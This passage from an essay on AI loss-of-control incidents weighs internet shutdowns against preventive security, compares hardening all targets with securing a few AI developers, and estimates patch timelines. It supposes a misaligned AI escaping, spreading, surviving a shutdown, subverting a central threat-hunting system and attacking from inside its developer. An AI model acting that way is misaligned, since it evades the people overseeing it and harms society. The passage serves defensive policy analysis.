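The 10% is only an illustration, but at that rate each day of a shutdown would cost more than twice as much as the whole NotPetya attack. A government would have to accept this cost while still unsure how far the AI had spread. A shutdown would also hinder the defenders, who use the internet to distribute fixes and coordinate. Any surviving copies of the AI could start spreading again when the shutdown ended. Cutting off the large data centres that a frontier model needs would do much less harm, though small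 models could survive elsewhere.

Prevention looks easy compared with these options. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and make systems secure by design. Neither measure requires anyone to know in advance what an escaped AI would do.

### A few developers or everyone?

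Refusing to buy AI helps a little against economic dependence, but it does nothing to stop an AI that breaks in. However, only a few companies train the most capable models, so better security at those companies could protect everyone.

Buterin prefers to make the whole world harder to attack, and warns that a powerful AI could subvert a central system for hunting down threats and use it for its own attack. Kokotajlo would also choose protection where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. Kokotajlo thinks the most important thing is that the strongest AIs at any given time are aligned.

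Protecting the targets works against more than one kind of attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if people could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, they would also be safer from a rogue state or a company that used one to seize power. But protecting the targets requires improving security at millions of organisations, many of which are slow to install ordinary fixes.

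Security at AI developers can give defenders more time to find flaws and write fixes. If open-weight models are five months behind the best closed models and system owners take three months to install fixes, defenders must finish within about two months for the fixes to be in place before anyone can download a comparable model. If owners took only two weeks, defenders would have four and a half months. A misaligned model already inside its developer could attack without waiting for an open-weight release, so the developer would have to contain it from the start.
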